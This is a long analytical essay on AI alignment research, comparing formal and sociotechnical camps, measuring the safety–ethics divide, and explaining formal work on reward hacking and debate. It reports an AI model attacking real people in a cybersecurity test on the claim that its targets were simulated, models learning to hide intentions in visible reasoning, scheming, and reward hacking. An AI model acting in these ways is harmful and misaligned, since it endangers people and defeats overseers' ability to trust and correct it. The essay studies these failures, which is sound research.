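Formal researchers also disagree about what the mathematics is for. *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research* (adamShimi, 2021) argues that "what matters is deconfusion, not formalization". Deconfusion is MIRI's word for becoming less confused about a subject. adamShimi had the impression that MIRI, in its older work, aimed to turn every relevant philosophical problem into mathematics and then build the result. Few people in the field still thought this was possible, at least in the time available, and many expected powerful AI to come from neural networks that nobody had designed on paper.

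Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that the work had always been about deconfusion, and that MIRI had done "a terrible job" of explaining this. In his account, the researchers had tried to sketch how to align a powerful system, immediately run into puzzles about self-reference and counterfactuals, and wanted to resolve them before returning to the sketch. A finished design would not look like decision theory, any more than a good chess program looks like a proof that a computer can play chess, but someone who doesn't understand how a computer could play chess is badly placed to write the program.

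Both sides of the exchange used Judea Pearl's theory of causality as an example. Pearl gave seeing and doing separate notation, with rules for when one can be worked out from the other. For example, a falling barometer is a sign of a coming storm, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't cause one. Bensinger thought this work cleared up a confusion rather than merely formalizing something people already understood. adamShimi answered that Scott Garrabrant's later work at MIRI had questioned some of Pearl's assumptions, so even a very successful formalism may not be the right one.

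The two were closer than they first appeared, since both wanted clear ideas and thought mathematics could help. The dispute still matters for deciding who can contribute. adamShimi thought most of the field's big insights had come from less formal work, but had mentored people who believed they needed advanced mathematics to do anything useful in alignment.

The distinction also matters for judging results. Joe Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* defines conceptual research by how it can be evaluated, not by the skills needed to produce it. Other people can check a theorem line by line, though they can't learn from this whether the theorem is about the right thing. They have no comparable way to check a researcher's claim to be less confused. This makes formal results attractive to a young field, and it is also why adamShimi worried that formal models look more "serious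 and research-like" than the intuitions they are supposed to clarify.

### Theory groups and their money

Formal work continued after MIRI turned to policy. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Paul Christiano rejoined as executive director in 2026, starts from trained neural networks instead of ideal agents. It wants to explain mechanically why a network behaves as it does, use the explanation to predict its behavior in new situations, and use the predictions to train it better.

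The attraction is easier to see in a much simpler program, one that misbehaves only when two dice both come up six. Running it 20 times leaves a 57 per cent chance of never seeing the fault, but someone who understands the program can work out the failure rate, 1 in 36, without running it. Today's language models are far too complicated for this kind of analysis. ARC is betting that explanations exist and that a computer can search for them, much as training searches for the network itself. Christiano gives the most ambitious version about a 10 per cent chance of succeeding in time, and thinks that is high enough to justify the work.

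Public money also funds alignment research. The Alignment Project, a fund led by UK AISI, had £15 million when Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Leads the Way with £15m AI Alignment Project* reported on it, and UK AISI now puts it at over £27 million. Its backers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Canadian and Australian public bodies, and the British research agency ARIA. ARIA has also funded work on guaranteed safe AI, which aims at systems with mathematical safety guarantees. The fund also supports work outside theory. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, part of its research agenda, covers how to reduce systematic human error in the judgements used to train models.

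### Aligned to whom?

In July 2023, as governments and companies were starting to invest heavily in AI safety, the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson published an editorial in *Science* called "AI safety on whose terms?" They argued that the prevailing technical agenda was inadequate and that only a sociotechnical approach could limit the dangers. Their title raises the same difficulty as Pidd's "improvement for whom?"

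Later that year Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed evaluating AI systems at three layers: capability (what the model produces), human interaction (what happens when people use it), and systemic impact (how it affects society and institutions). For a chatbot that answers medical questions, a capability test would measure how often its answers are wrong. A researcher at the second layer would watch patients use the chatbot, and might find that they trust a confident wrong answer more than a hesitant right one. A researcher at the third layer might ask whether health services had started closing clinics because the chatbot was cheaper, an effect that better capability scores could make worse.

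Sociotechnical researchers say that technical work cannot settle whose values count. Großmann gives the example of researchers who wanted to remove gender bias from a language system. They broke the link between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female". Somebody had to decide that the first was a harmful stereotype and the second was part of the word's meaning. They could not have learned this from the statistics of the text, since both links were present there.

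One answer is to align AI with principles that come out of a fair process, instead of looking for the correct values. Großmann prefers this to assuming a single correct value system, but objects that it only moves the problem, because someone must define a fair process. That is true, but moving the problem can help, since people who disagree bitterly about taxes often accept the same election result.

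Großmann's more difficult objection is that the AI may change the values it is meant to match. If millions of people talk to AI systems every day, they may gradually become more willing to let the systems act on their own. A developer who surveys users five years later could find that the unchanged system now matches their values very well.

Where researchers draw the boundary of the problem also benefits some people over others. If a system is aligned when it does what its developer intended, a recommendation system built to maximise clicks is aligned when it does so, however badly it affects people who can't stop clicking. The developer in effect sets the standard for judging its own system, and the harm is left for other fields to study. Researchers on fairness in machine learning had already described "abstraction traps" of this kind.

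Some people also gain from a broad definition of alignment. In an interview mentioned in MIRI's *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024), Yudkowsky wanted different names for stopping AI from killing everyone and for making banks' AI systems lend fairly. He presumably feared that, under one name, the second project would take money and attention meant for the first. So each camp accuses the other, with some justification, of gaining from how the field is defined.

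### The people who supervise

AISI researchers have since connected the two camps' worries more closely. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues point out that human judgement enters at every stage of alignment training. People choose the data, say which answers they prefer, audit the finished system and oversee it in use. Researchers know little about how good these judgements are. The paper identifies five bottlenecks: biased and context-sensitive judgement, contested values, limited attention, limited ability to reason about what would have happened otherwise, and limited expertise.

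Lazar and Nelson had only the second of these problems in mind. The others would remain even if everybody had the same values. A tired expert checking 400 pages of code will miss things whoever pays her. Voudouris and colleagues also worry about supervising systems that operate beyond unaided human expertise, which is the starting point of the formal camp's argument about testing. They turn to psychology and the social sciences for help, whereas MIRI turned to logic. Irving, who described Adversaria and Basinland, co-wrote the paper.

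Other sociotechnical work from 2026 looks at AI systems in use. Participants in the workshop behind *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (2026) stressed that deployment reveals problems that model-centred evaluations miss. But the barrier they named most often was a lack of theory about how people and AI systems interact. The theory they wanted was closer to the psychology of teams than to decision theory.

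Kirk and Summerfield's *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* is about what a personalised system does to its user over time. A companion chatbot might cheer up a lonely person every evening but leave them with fewer friends a year later. A rater who sees one conversation at a time couldn't notice this.

### What the laboratories do

To train a chatbot on human judgements, companies usually have raters compare pairs of answers. A second model learns from these comparisons to score each answer. If two answers score a and b, the predicted chance that a rater prefers the first is 1/(1 + e^−(a−b)). The company then trains the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers.

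Suppose raters prefer a blunt answer to a gentle one 60 per cent of the time. The answers' fitted scores will differ by about 0.4, and training will push the model towards bluntness. The scores will be the same whether every rater is undecided and chooses the blunt answer six times in ten, or six raters in ten always want bluntness and the other four strongly dislike it. In the second case, the company training the model will annoy two-fifths of its users. It could discover this split by recording who chose which answer, but it would still have to decide what to do about it.

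Sociotechnical critics have also examined the raters' task. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) describes each comparison as a small act of interpretation. A rater instructed to be helpful and avoid harm must work out what the user wants and decide which principle matters more in that case before choosing an answer. If raters repeatedly put helpfulness first, it becomes the higher principle in practice, even if no document ranks it that way.

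Companies increasingly use AI for some of the judging. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) explains that one model can judge another's answers against a "constitution", a set of rules written by people. This is cheaper than using human raters and may work on tasks too hard for them. It has worked even when both models started as copies of the same one. In another method, debate, AI systems argue opposite sides of a question. Besides training models, laboratories run experiments to see how they generalise, monitor them in use and search their internal workings for signs of misalignment.

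Supporters can cite *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), in which Evan Hubinger of Anthropic judged most current language models to be "pretty well aligned", though he remained very worried about future ones. A test the following year gave reasons for caution about current models too. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test to find out why. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

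Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model appears to think it is in a simulation. This fits the schemer calculation, in which a single failure is conclusive but a pass may be very weak evidence. The investigation also supports empirical work, because neither a theorem about ideal agents nor a study of institutions would have shown that the model's excuses were bad.

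The formal camp objects that the laboratories measure something other than alignment. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) says that nobody can measure alignment directly, so researchers study proxies such as honesty tests and models deliberately trained to misbehave. Mistakes about what the proxies mean can go unnoticed, especially if AI systems do the research. If five reviewers each miss a certain error one time in ten, they will all miss it only once in 100,000 attempts if they are independent, but might all miss it one time in ten if they are copies of one model.

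Sociotechnical researchers complain about the raters and users on whom the method depends. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), people prefer fluent, agreeable answers that inspire confidence, even when these make them less sceptical and more reliant on the system. If that is right, training on their preferences will tend to produce models that are harder to supervise. A formal researcher could make the same criticism by saying that the score is a bad proxy and becomes a worse one when optimised, so on this point the camps disagree mainly about which kinds of researchers to hire.

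### One word for three aims

The companies, MIRI and the sociotechnical researchers all call their work alignment. *Position* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026), the paper on competing technical priorities mentioned in the first section, sorts the uses of the word into three ideals.

| Ideal | What people want to align | What they want to align it to |
|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | A model's measurable behaviour | The developer's intentions |
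| Social judiciousness | AI systems in realistic use | An outside moral or social standard |
| Takeover avoidance | What a future, very powerful system optimises for | Targets that don't lead it to seize control |

The phrase "AI alignment" first appeared around 2016 among people concerned with takeover, and its other uses came later. The ideals don't match the camps exactly, since someone could study takeover by experiment or prove theorems about fairness. In practice, though, MIRI worked on the third ideal, Lazar and Nelson wrote mostly about the second, and much company work serves the first.

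Jha and colleagues argue that progress towards one ideal can set back another. A model that invents fewer facts benefits society by spreading less misinformation, but the same improvement may also help it understand its own situation, including whether someone is testing it. Similarly, a company may make its product more reliable by training a model's visible reasoning until nothing in it offends users, but this may also teach the model to hide its intentions.

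Jha and colleagues conclude that no single ideal can contain all three, which doesn't follow. A car buyer wants both low fuel consumption and protection in a crash. Extra weight improves protection but raises fuel consumption, yet the buyer still has a single aim, a good car. Jha and colleagues also haven't measured how often the conflicts occur. They propose studying whether work on invented facts also makes models better at scheming, which would be worth knowing. Their more modest advice, that researchers should state what they are aligning and to what, would prevent a good deal of confusion with almost no effort. In their example, an official who is worried about a system that copies itself orders an "alignment audit" and receives a study of demographic bias, or the other way round.

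### Where the camps contradict each other

The formal and sociotechnical camps often study different things. For example, proving that a system meets its specification does not conflict with asking who wrote the specification.

They do disagree about whether the goal of alignment can be fixed. A guarantee needs a fixed specification, while Großmann expects values to keep changing, partly under the influence of AI. Formal researchers can reply that some properties are worth guaranteeing whatever people come to value. For example, almost everyone who disagrees about free speech or taxes would still want to be able to switch the system off. This is a good reply for a few basic properties, but it does not help anyone who hopes to specify human values as a whole and prove that a machine respects them.

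Großmann also denies that safe parts guarantee a safe society. Several trading systems might each serve their own client faithfully, yet together they could cause a crash that none of the clients wanted. A theorist who tried to model the whole market would have to include frightened investors, regulators and any new rules the regulators adopt after the crash, and would then be studying much the same thing as the sociotechnical camp.

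The two camps disagree most sharply about failure. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* says that "perfect" agents are neither realistic nor desirable, because people learn from failures and improvise around them. This sounds reckless to someone who expects a superintelligent system to seize control at its first real opportunity, since nobody would be left in a position to learn. Both views are reasonable for the failures their holders have in mind. A benefits office can learn from a chatbot that misreads a form, if someone notices the error and the claimant gets the money.

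The argument therefore depends largely on how likely a takeover is. Jha and colleagues reason that almost nobody wants one, so researchers who put other ideals first must find it implausible. That doesn't necessarily follow, because a person might think a takeover quite possible but doubt that anyone can do useful work on it yet, or think that the harm already happening should take priority. But they are right that the disagreement is partly about facts. Better evidence about how capable systems behave, which neither a theorem nor a fair vote can supply, could change some minds.

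## Is alignment research splitting as operational research did?

Alignment research meets some of the conditions that preceded operational research's split, but its deepest measured division is a different one, between AI safety and AI ethics. Several studies have found that people in these two fields seldom work together. The studies do not show whether researchers who prove theorems have lost touch with researchers who study institutions.

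### Who writes with whom

People noticed the gap between AI safety and AI ethics before anyone measured it. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020) describes earlier accounts of two communities, one concerned with AI already in use and the other with much more powerful future systems. Some people on each side thought the other side was working on the less important problem.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, set out to measure the gap between the two fields. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to discard papers that were mainly about something else. This left 6,442 papers. They classified papers with only safety terms as safety, those with only ethics terms as ethics, and those with both as mixed, and labelled authors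 based on their papers. They then drew a network of the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers, linking any two who had written a paper together.

They report that 83.1 per cent of the links joined two authors on the same side. Of the links involving a safety author, 73.5 per cent joined two safety authors, and of those involving an ethics author, 68.2 per cent joined two ethics authors. These percentages imply that of every 100 links, about 47 joined two safety authors, 36 joined two ethics authors and 17 crossed the divide. If authors had ignored the divide when choosing partners, about half of the links would have crossed it.

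Roytburg and Miller describe the 83 per cent as links between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics. That can't be quite right, because if one co-author wrote only safety papers and the other only ethics papers, their joint paper would have to be both. Every link across the divide must therefore involve at least one mixed author whom the calculation assigned to a side. Mixed authors make up 51 per cent of the network.

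The method also makes co-authors look more alike than they are. Suppose two people have two papers each, one of which they wrote together. Half the evidence for each person's label then comes from the same paper. Roytburg and Miller compared their results with networks whose labels they had shuffled at random, but shuffling removes the resemblance that shared papers create, so the comparison can't correct for it. The division is probably real, but it is weaker than the 83 per cent figure suggests.

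Their finding about go-betweens is weaker still. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors, about 46 people, lie on 58.0 per cent of the shortest routes between safety and ethics, but the figure is 52.9 per cent even when the labels are shuffled. A few people have a great many co-authors, so most routes through the network pass through them whatever the subject.

Roytburg and Miller also counted how many pairs of authors a short chain of co-authors connects.

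| Length of chain | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 links | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| Up to 5 links | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| Up to 7 links | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

If the safety and ethics labels were shuffled among authors, chains of up to five links would connect 21.5 per cent of the mixed pairs, so the divide does lengthen the chains between the two groups. But within five links, an ethics author is slightly more likely to reach a given safety author than to reach another given ethics author.

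### Who refers to whom

Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship rather than citations, which they considered a noisier sign of collaboration. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* wrongly describes their work as a citation study. The difference matters because researchers who never write a paper together may still read each other's work for years.

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) examined the content of 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers, many of them from the websites of laboratories and individual researchers. They used a language model to score how far each paper engaged with the other field and combined the two fields' ideas. Three-quarters of the ethics papers and 60 per cent of the safety papers never referred to the other field. By the model's scores, 95.4 per cent of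 all papers did not seriously engage with the other field. Only 59 built a real connection, and 32, mostly from ethics, attacked the other field's whole approach.

The study has no baseline for these numbers. Most papers on a narrow technical subject ignore most neighbouring subjects, and someone who has found a bug in a robot's reward signal has little reason to discuss facial recognition. The scoring was also difficult. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers, their agreement with the model was at first only 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combining ideas, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they had read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the higher figures are not an independent check. Still, the study used a different method and a different set of papers from the co-authorship study, and its results point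 the same way.

### A different dividing line

The division between safety and ethics differs from the one between formal and sociotechnical work. For example, a proof that two definitions of fairness conflict is formal work on ethics, while a study of how tired engineers supervise a coding agent is sociotechnical work on safety. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found mathematics in both fields, including ethics research on the trade-off between fairness and accuracy and safety research on idealised agents.

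The two divisions overlap. Roytburg and Miller include "formal verification" among their safety terms and "sociotechnical perspective" among their ethics terms. But their safety terms also include "red teaming" and "jailbreaking", which involve attacking real models to see how they behave. A theorist would therefore count as staying inside safety whether they wrote only with red-teamers or only with other theorists. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left out self-described "sociotechnical AI safety" work because they found it unclear what the term covered, but that work would be the most useful to include in a study of the formal and sociotechnical camps.

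An older survey comes closer. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) reports that Kirchner and colleagues sorted the alignment literature into five clusters, one of which was foundational theory, including agent foundations. Theorists were therefore writing about distinct subjects, but they may still have read other alignment research, just as heart and kidney specialists write about different subjects and still refer patients to each other.

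### Aligned to what?

The sociotechnical camp is also hard to find in the literature. In their July 2026 survey of language technology, Dönmez and Falenska classed 291 of 497 alignment papers as sociotechnical. Yet the stem "sociotech" appeared in only four abstracts and no titles across all the papers they had collected from the field since 2022. Most of the researchers whose work they classed as sociotechnical don't seem to use the label themselves.

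Of the remaining 281 papers, 69, or about a quarter, got the label "underspecified" for what the model was to be aligned to, compared with 62 for safety. Leaving the target open can be reasonable. The simplex method works for any linear objective, and a paper on a faster way to train models from people's preferences can leave the choice of preferences to whoever uses the method. But a factory owner has to enter an objective to run the simplex method, and so knows there is one, whereas a developer who downloads a popular collection of rated answers may never notice that the ratings reflect particular people's preferences.

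Dönmez and Falenska read the papers on values, morals and culture more closely. Some researchers measured values with established instruments from psychology, while others used "values" for whatever they could detect in a model or optimise it for. Pidd asked "improvement for whom?" to criticise hard OR, but here the question applies to papers on the social side of alignment.

### Journals and teachers

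In American OR, theory already made up about three-quarters of the sampled articles by around 1960. Alignment research also has a dominant style, but it is experimental. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe safety research as mostly about the technical behaviour of models, such as how they respond to attacks. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) studied five AI companies and six American universities, and found that the companies' safety research increasingly concentrated on training methods and testing models before release.

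Journals have less power over alignment research than they had over OR. An editor of *Operations Research* could keep American researchers from building careers on soft OR by declining to publish it. Safety research has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, and much of it first appears as preprints and blog posts. If a conference rejects a paper, the researcher can post it online the same day, although people at AI companies may ignore it.

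An experimental field can lose touch with practice too. Strauss and colleagues note that researchers build tests around failures they already know about, often in older models. Someone could spend years raising scores on such tests, much as an OR theorist could spend years studying a queue that didn't exist in practice. One style did become dominant early in alignment research, as in OR, but this experimental style makes contact with real systems easier, and no small group of editors protects it.

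Ackoff also blamed university courses taught by people who had never practised. There is little evidence on whether this applies to alignment. Strauss and colleagues observe that academic experts constantly move to company laboratories and back, which suggests that students often meet people with practical experience. But they also found surprisingly little co-authorship between companies and universities. Neither observation shows who teaches alignment or what practical experience those teachers have.

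It also isn't obvious what would count as practice in alignment. An OR professor who knew too little about industry could spend a summer at a steelworks. A lecturer who has trained a chatbot at a company has done part of the job but may never have watched a benefits office use it, and nobody has practised aligning a superintelligent system. On present evidence, inexperience with models looks like a smaller problem in alignment than inexperience with the places where people use them.

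### Contact with users

Strauss and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts of 9,439 generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025 for words related to high-risk uses and harms, including medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. They found such words in 4 per cent of the companies' papers and 6 per cent of the universities'. They divided the credit for joint papers, which gave the companies about nine papers on medicine and six on behavioural risks such as persuasion and flattery.

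The percentages are shares of all generative AI papers, including many unrelated to safety. A keyword search also misses papers that use other words. Even so, six papers on behavioural risks in five years is very few for companies whose products people talk to all day.

Tomlinson's warning against judging OR by its papers applies here. AI companies have records of what users ask and where models fail, and they change their models in response, so they may know far more about users than they publish. But a sceptic could have asked the Coal Board's managers whether the OR group had helped them. Strauss and colleagues argue that AI companies, by contrast, have reasons to keep their records private, since the records could help competitors or people suing them. Without those records, outsiders can't tell whether a company has done good unpublished work or none.

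Records of conversations are also a limited kind of contact. They contain only what people typed, so a patient who gave up on a medical chatbot after two questions leaves almost nothing in them. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that participatory methods, in which the people affected help to design or judge a system, were almost entirely absent from safety research. Unlike the OR professors who lost contact with factories, the companies still observe their users, but mostly from a distance, and few researchers outside the companies can observe them at all.

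### Venues, funders and words

The two sides of operational research ended up largely in different journals and different countries. AI ethics researchers have their own conferences, while safety researchers publish at general machine learning conferences or online. The new International Association for Safe and Ethical AI tries to bring them together. Roytburg and Miller welcome it but note that even its call for papers puts safety and ethics in separate tracks. They want joint tracks with mixed panels of reviewers, and shared tests, such as one that requires a model both to resist jailbreaking (tricks that get it to ignore its rules) and to treat different groups fairly.

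*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* calls such plans for unification premature and recommends separate pools of reviewers for different kinds of alignment research. This resembles how the leading American information systems journal opened to qualitative work, by appointing editors who could judge it. Separate reviewers within one conference could do the same for alignment, even though separating them sounds likely to cause a split. A paper that belongs to both pools would be a problem, because each pool might expect the other to review it.

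Funding shows less sign of separation. The Alignment Project, for example, pays for both theory and other kinds of work. But that is only one fund, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh leave open how far money drives the quarrel between safety and ethics.

The vocabularies have clearly diverged. "Alignment" has several meanings, as the previous section described. Roytburg and Miller match terms that ethics and safety researchers use for related problems. They pair transparency in ethics with interpretability in safety, and accountability with scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work is too difficult or plentiful for people to check unaided. Researchers who search only for their own field's term can easily miss related work and repeat it.

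### Who might take the work

Analytics specialists took over much of the work operational researchers had hoped to do. AI may do the same to alignment researchers. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes a system in which four AI agents survey the literature on a particular failure and five others then try to fix it. Each of the five proposes a method, trains the model with limited computing power, and sends it to a separate evaluator that keeps some of the test data hidden. The agents see one another's results on a leaderboard and try again. A run lasts at most 48 hours.

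People describe the failure and choose the score before the agents start, so the agents are like a hard OR analyst who is given the objective and constraints. If such systems keep improving, they will probably take over routine experimental work first, leaving people to decide what counts as a failure and whether the score measures it. Theorists and sociotechnical researchers both care about those decisions and might find that they need each other. They might also lose the experimental colleagues who now give them something in common to argue about.

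This condition is therefore beginning to hold, but companies that use AI systems to correct other AI systems face a problem that OR never had with tools such as regression. They have to know whether they can trust the correcting systems, which might deliberately hide something.

### Where the comparison fails

In OR, the divide was between universities and practitioners. In alignment, many of the people who build the models also write the most influential papers. In Strauss and colleagues' data, company papers on generative AI averaged 78 citations and university papers 22. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety and reliability research than any of the six universities. This lowers the risk of the split that Ackoff described, because researchers who work closely with the people training a model will soon find out if their methods are useless.

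A split between AI companies and outside researchers would do more harm than the one in operational research (OR). When American OR professors lost touch with industry, a steel company could still see whether a production plan worked. If outside researchers lose touch with AI companies, the public has to rely on the companies' own claims about whether their alignment methods work. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, coded ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attack on its main claim. With only ten papers and one coder, the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28 per cent, but even that would leave most claims unchecked.

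Corbett and Van Wassenhove feared that OR was losing the people who worked between theory and consulting. Experiments dominate alignment research, so it has plenty of people who work with real models, and their results can change minds in both camps. This lowers the risk of a split, but these researchers don't necessarily connect the camps. Among the 59 papers in which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found safety and ethics brought together, none dealt with making models robust against attack, which was the subject of a fifth of the disengaged papers. The two fields overlap mostly on whose values a model should follow, and much less on its engineering.

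OR's failures were mostly local, and people could learn from them. If a factory makes too much of one product, its managers see the mistake in the accounts and change the plan. Many alignment failures are similar. For example, a company can retrain a chatbot that flatters its users. But for the worst failures, as Navaie argues, researchers must show that something will never happen, and they can't learn from letting it happen.

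Navaie compares this with aviation, where designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence from flights alone would take about three billion hours without a catastrophe, or some 340,000 years for one aircraft flying continuously. Engineers instead analyse the parts, add back-up systems and study past accidents. Alignment researchers have no comparable accident records for a loss of control, and Navaie does not propose the same target for AI. But they also need to combine several kinds of evidence. They need theory for situations that nobody can safely test, and knowledge of organisations to judge whether anyone will act on a warning. A split between the people who have these two kinds of knowledge would therefore do more harm than it did in OR.

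The last difference is that alignment research is changing faster than OR did. Ackoff complained about American OR's devotion to technique in 1957 and gave his York papers in 1978, and *Operations Research* published a defence of soft OR in 2021, after his death. MIRI changed its main programme several times in under ten years. Fast change makes a lasting split less likely, because camps become entrenched through degree courses, journals and generations of students who have met only one side. It also makes the measurements go out of date quickly. Strauss and colleagues' data end before many of the systems now in use existed.

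But it leaves much less time to repair a split that does happen. OR could take forty years to argue over its split because the buses still ran and the airlines still found crews in the meantime. A company that must decide next month whether to release a model needs the theorist and the sociologist to be talking to each other now.

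## Which parts of alignment work gain from formalization?

Formalization has helped most where people already roughly agreed on the concepts and needed to work out their consequences. Alignment researchers now have a theorem about when a score is safe to optimize, a series of designs for supervising AI systems through debate, and proofs that particular programs lack certain faults. All of these rest on assumptions, and some of the most useful work has been finding out which assumptions fail.

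### Scores that a system can game

In reward hacking, a system raises its score while doing worse at the real task. For example, a boat in a racing game spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. Researchers had collected many such examples before *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition.

The definition compares policies, which are complete rules for how a system acts in every situation. A policy's true return is the average amount it delivers of what people want, and its proxy return is the average score it earns. A proxy is hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy return while lowering the true return. Otherwise, it is unhackable.

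| Policy | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 0 |

Switching from A to B raises both returns, so a developer who had seen only these two policies would have no reason to distrust the proxy. But switching from B to C raises the proxy return from 2 to 3 and lowers the true return from 2 to 0, so the proxy is hackable. It would be unhackable if the system could never find C. It would also be unhackable if C had a true return of 2, because a proxy is hackable only if some switch raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. Whether a proxy is safe therefore depends on which policies the system can find, and a more capable system will usually find more.

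A developer can sometimes leave something the owner values out of the score and still have an unhackable score, meaning that no option scores higher than another while being worth less to the owner. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A score that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. A score that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both of the other rooms, which are worth more together.

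This assumes that the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If it can also act at random, the first score, which looked safe, is hackable. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times in ten would earn 0.9 on average under that score, for work worth 1.9. If it switched to cleaning only the attic, its score would rise to 1 while the value of its work fell to 1.

The main theorem extends this to environments with finitely many situations and actions, where the reward depends only on the current situation and action. The set of policies must contain an open set, meaning some policy together with every policy that differs from it only by small changes in action probabilities. If a proxy is unhackable on such a set, and neither the proxy nor the true reward gives every policy the same return, the two must rank all policies in the set identically. The set of all policies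 meets this condition, and so does the set of policies whose return falls within some fixed amount of the best. A developer therefore can't avoid this result by assuming that training will find only high-scoring policies.

The factory from the first section shows why. Its profit was 30x + 20y, and its profit minus the harm from fumes was 30x + 10y. If a plan leaves some machine time and labour unused, the production office can adjust it slightly in any direction. Making one fewer unit of x and two more of y raises profit by 10 but lowers profit minus harm by 10. For any two weighted sums, some small change like this raises one and lowers the other, unless their weights are in the same proportions. A policy's return is also a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each situation.

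A finite list of policies allows more unhackable proxies. Skalse and colleagues prove that if at least two policies on the list behave differently, every true reward has a non-trivial unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently than the true reward does.

It was already well known that scores can go wrong, but the theorem shows that writing a narrow score more carefully will not, in general, make it safe to optimise without limit. Skalse and colleagues conclude that developers must restrict the available policies, limit how hard they optimise, or do something other than maximise a reward.

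They also admit that their definition is arguably too strict. A dishwashing score counts as hackable if some policy would solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, even though a robot is unlikely to find that policy while learning to wash dishes. A hackable proxy also does not always lead to hacking. In earlier experiments they cite, optimising deliberately imperfect proxies led to hacking in five of nine settings.

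The theorem also doesn't cover today's language models, because it applies to sets of policies that contain an open set. A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible conversations, so it can represent only a small subset of all policies, and that subset contains no open set. Skalse and colleagues show that some infinite sets of this kind allow unhackable proxies and others don't. It would be rash to assume that a real model's policies form a set that allows them, but the theorem doesn't rule it out.

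*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw and colleagues, 2024) loosened the definition by adding a base policy, such as typical human driving for a system that controls traffic. It considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under the base policy, as average speed does with short commutes. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it has a lower true return than the base policy. If A in the table were the base policy and C had a true return of 1.5, the proxy would still be hackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition, because C would be worse than B, but not under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, because C would be better than A.

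This standard is more practical, and later researchers have proved that a method meets it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a theorem under which the best policy for a repaired proxy does at least as well as the reference policy in true reward, which rules out hacking as Laidlaw and colleagues define it. Researchers needed an exact definition before they could loosen it or prove this result.

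### Judging an argument too long to read

Human judges score work poorly when they can't follow it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other in short turns, after which a person decides which gave the most true and useful information.

"AI Safety via Debate" uses complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory a computer needs to solve them, to estimate how much a limited judge could learn from a debate between two AI systems. It models the human judge as a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. On its own, the program can answer questions in the class P. If an AI system gives it a solution to check, such as a bus timetable that satisfies every driver's constraints, it can answer questions in NP, which is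 believed to be a larger class. With a debate whose length may also grow polynomially, it can answer questions in PSPACE, which contains every question a computer can answer using a polynomial amount of memory, even if that takes exponentially long. The debate theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly.

Counting prime numbers shows how a debate can save a judge so much work. Alice claims that there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. Bob disputes this, so she has to split her total into 15 up to 50 and 11 from 51 to 100. Bob knows that the second figure should be 10, so he chooses that half. They repeat this, with Bob always choosing the part with one prime too many, until Alice has to claim that a single number, perhaps 91, is prime. The judge can see that it is 7 times 13, and has had to check only a few additions and one number. A debate over the primes up to a million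 would take only about 20 rounds.

Irving and colleagues described such arguments as "analogies only". They wrote that debate's success with people depends on whether lying is harder than refuting a lie, which only experiments can settle.

Bob wins the prime-counting game because he can count the primes in each half. If the numbers had hundreds of digits, he couldn't. The theorem avoids this difficulty because it assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power.

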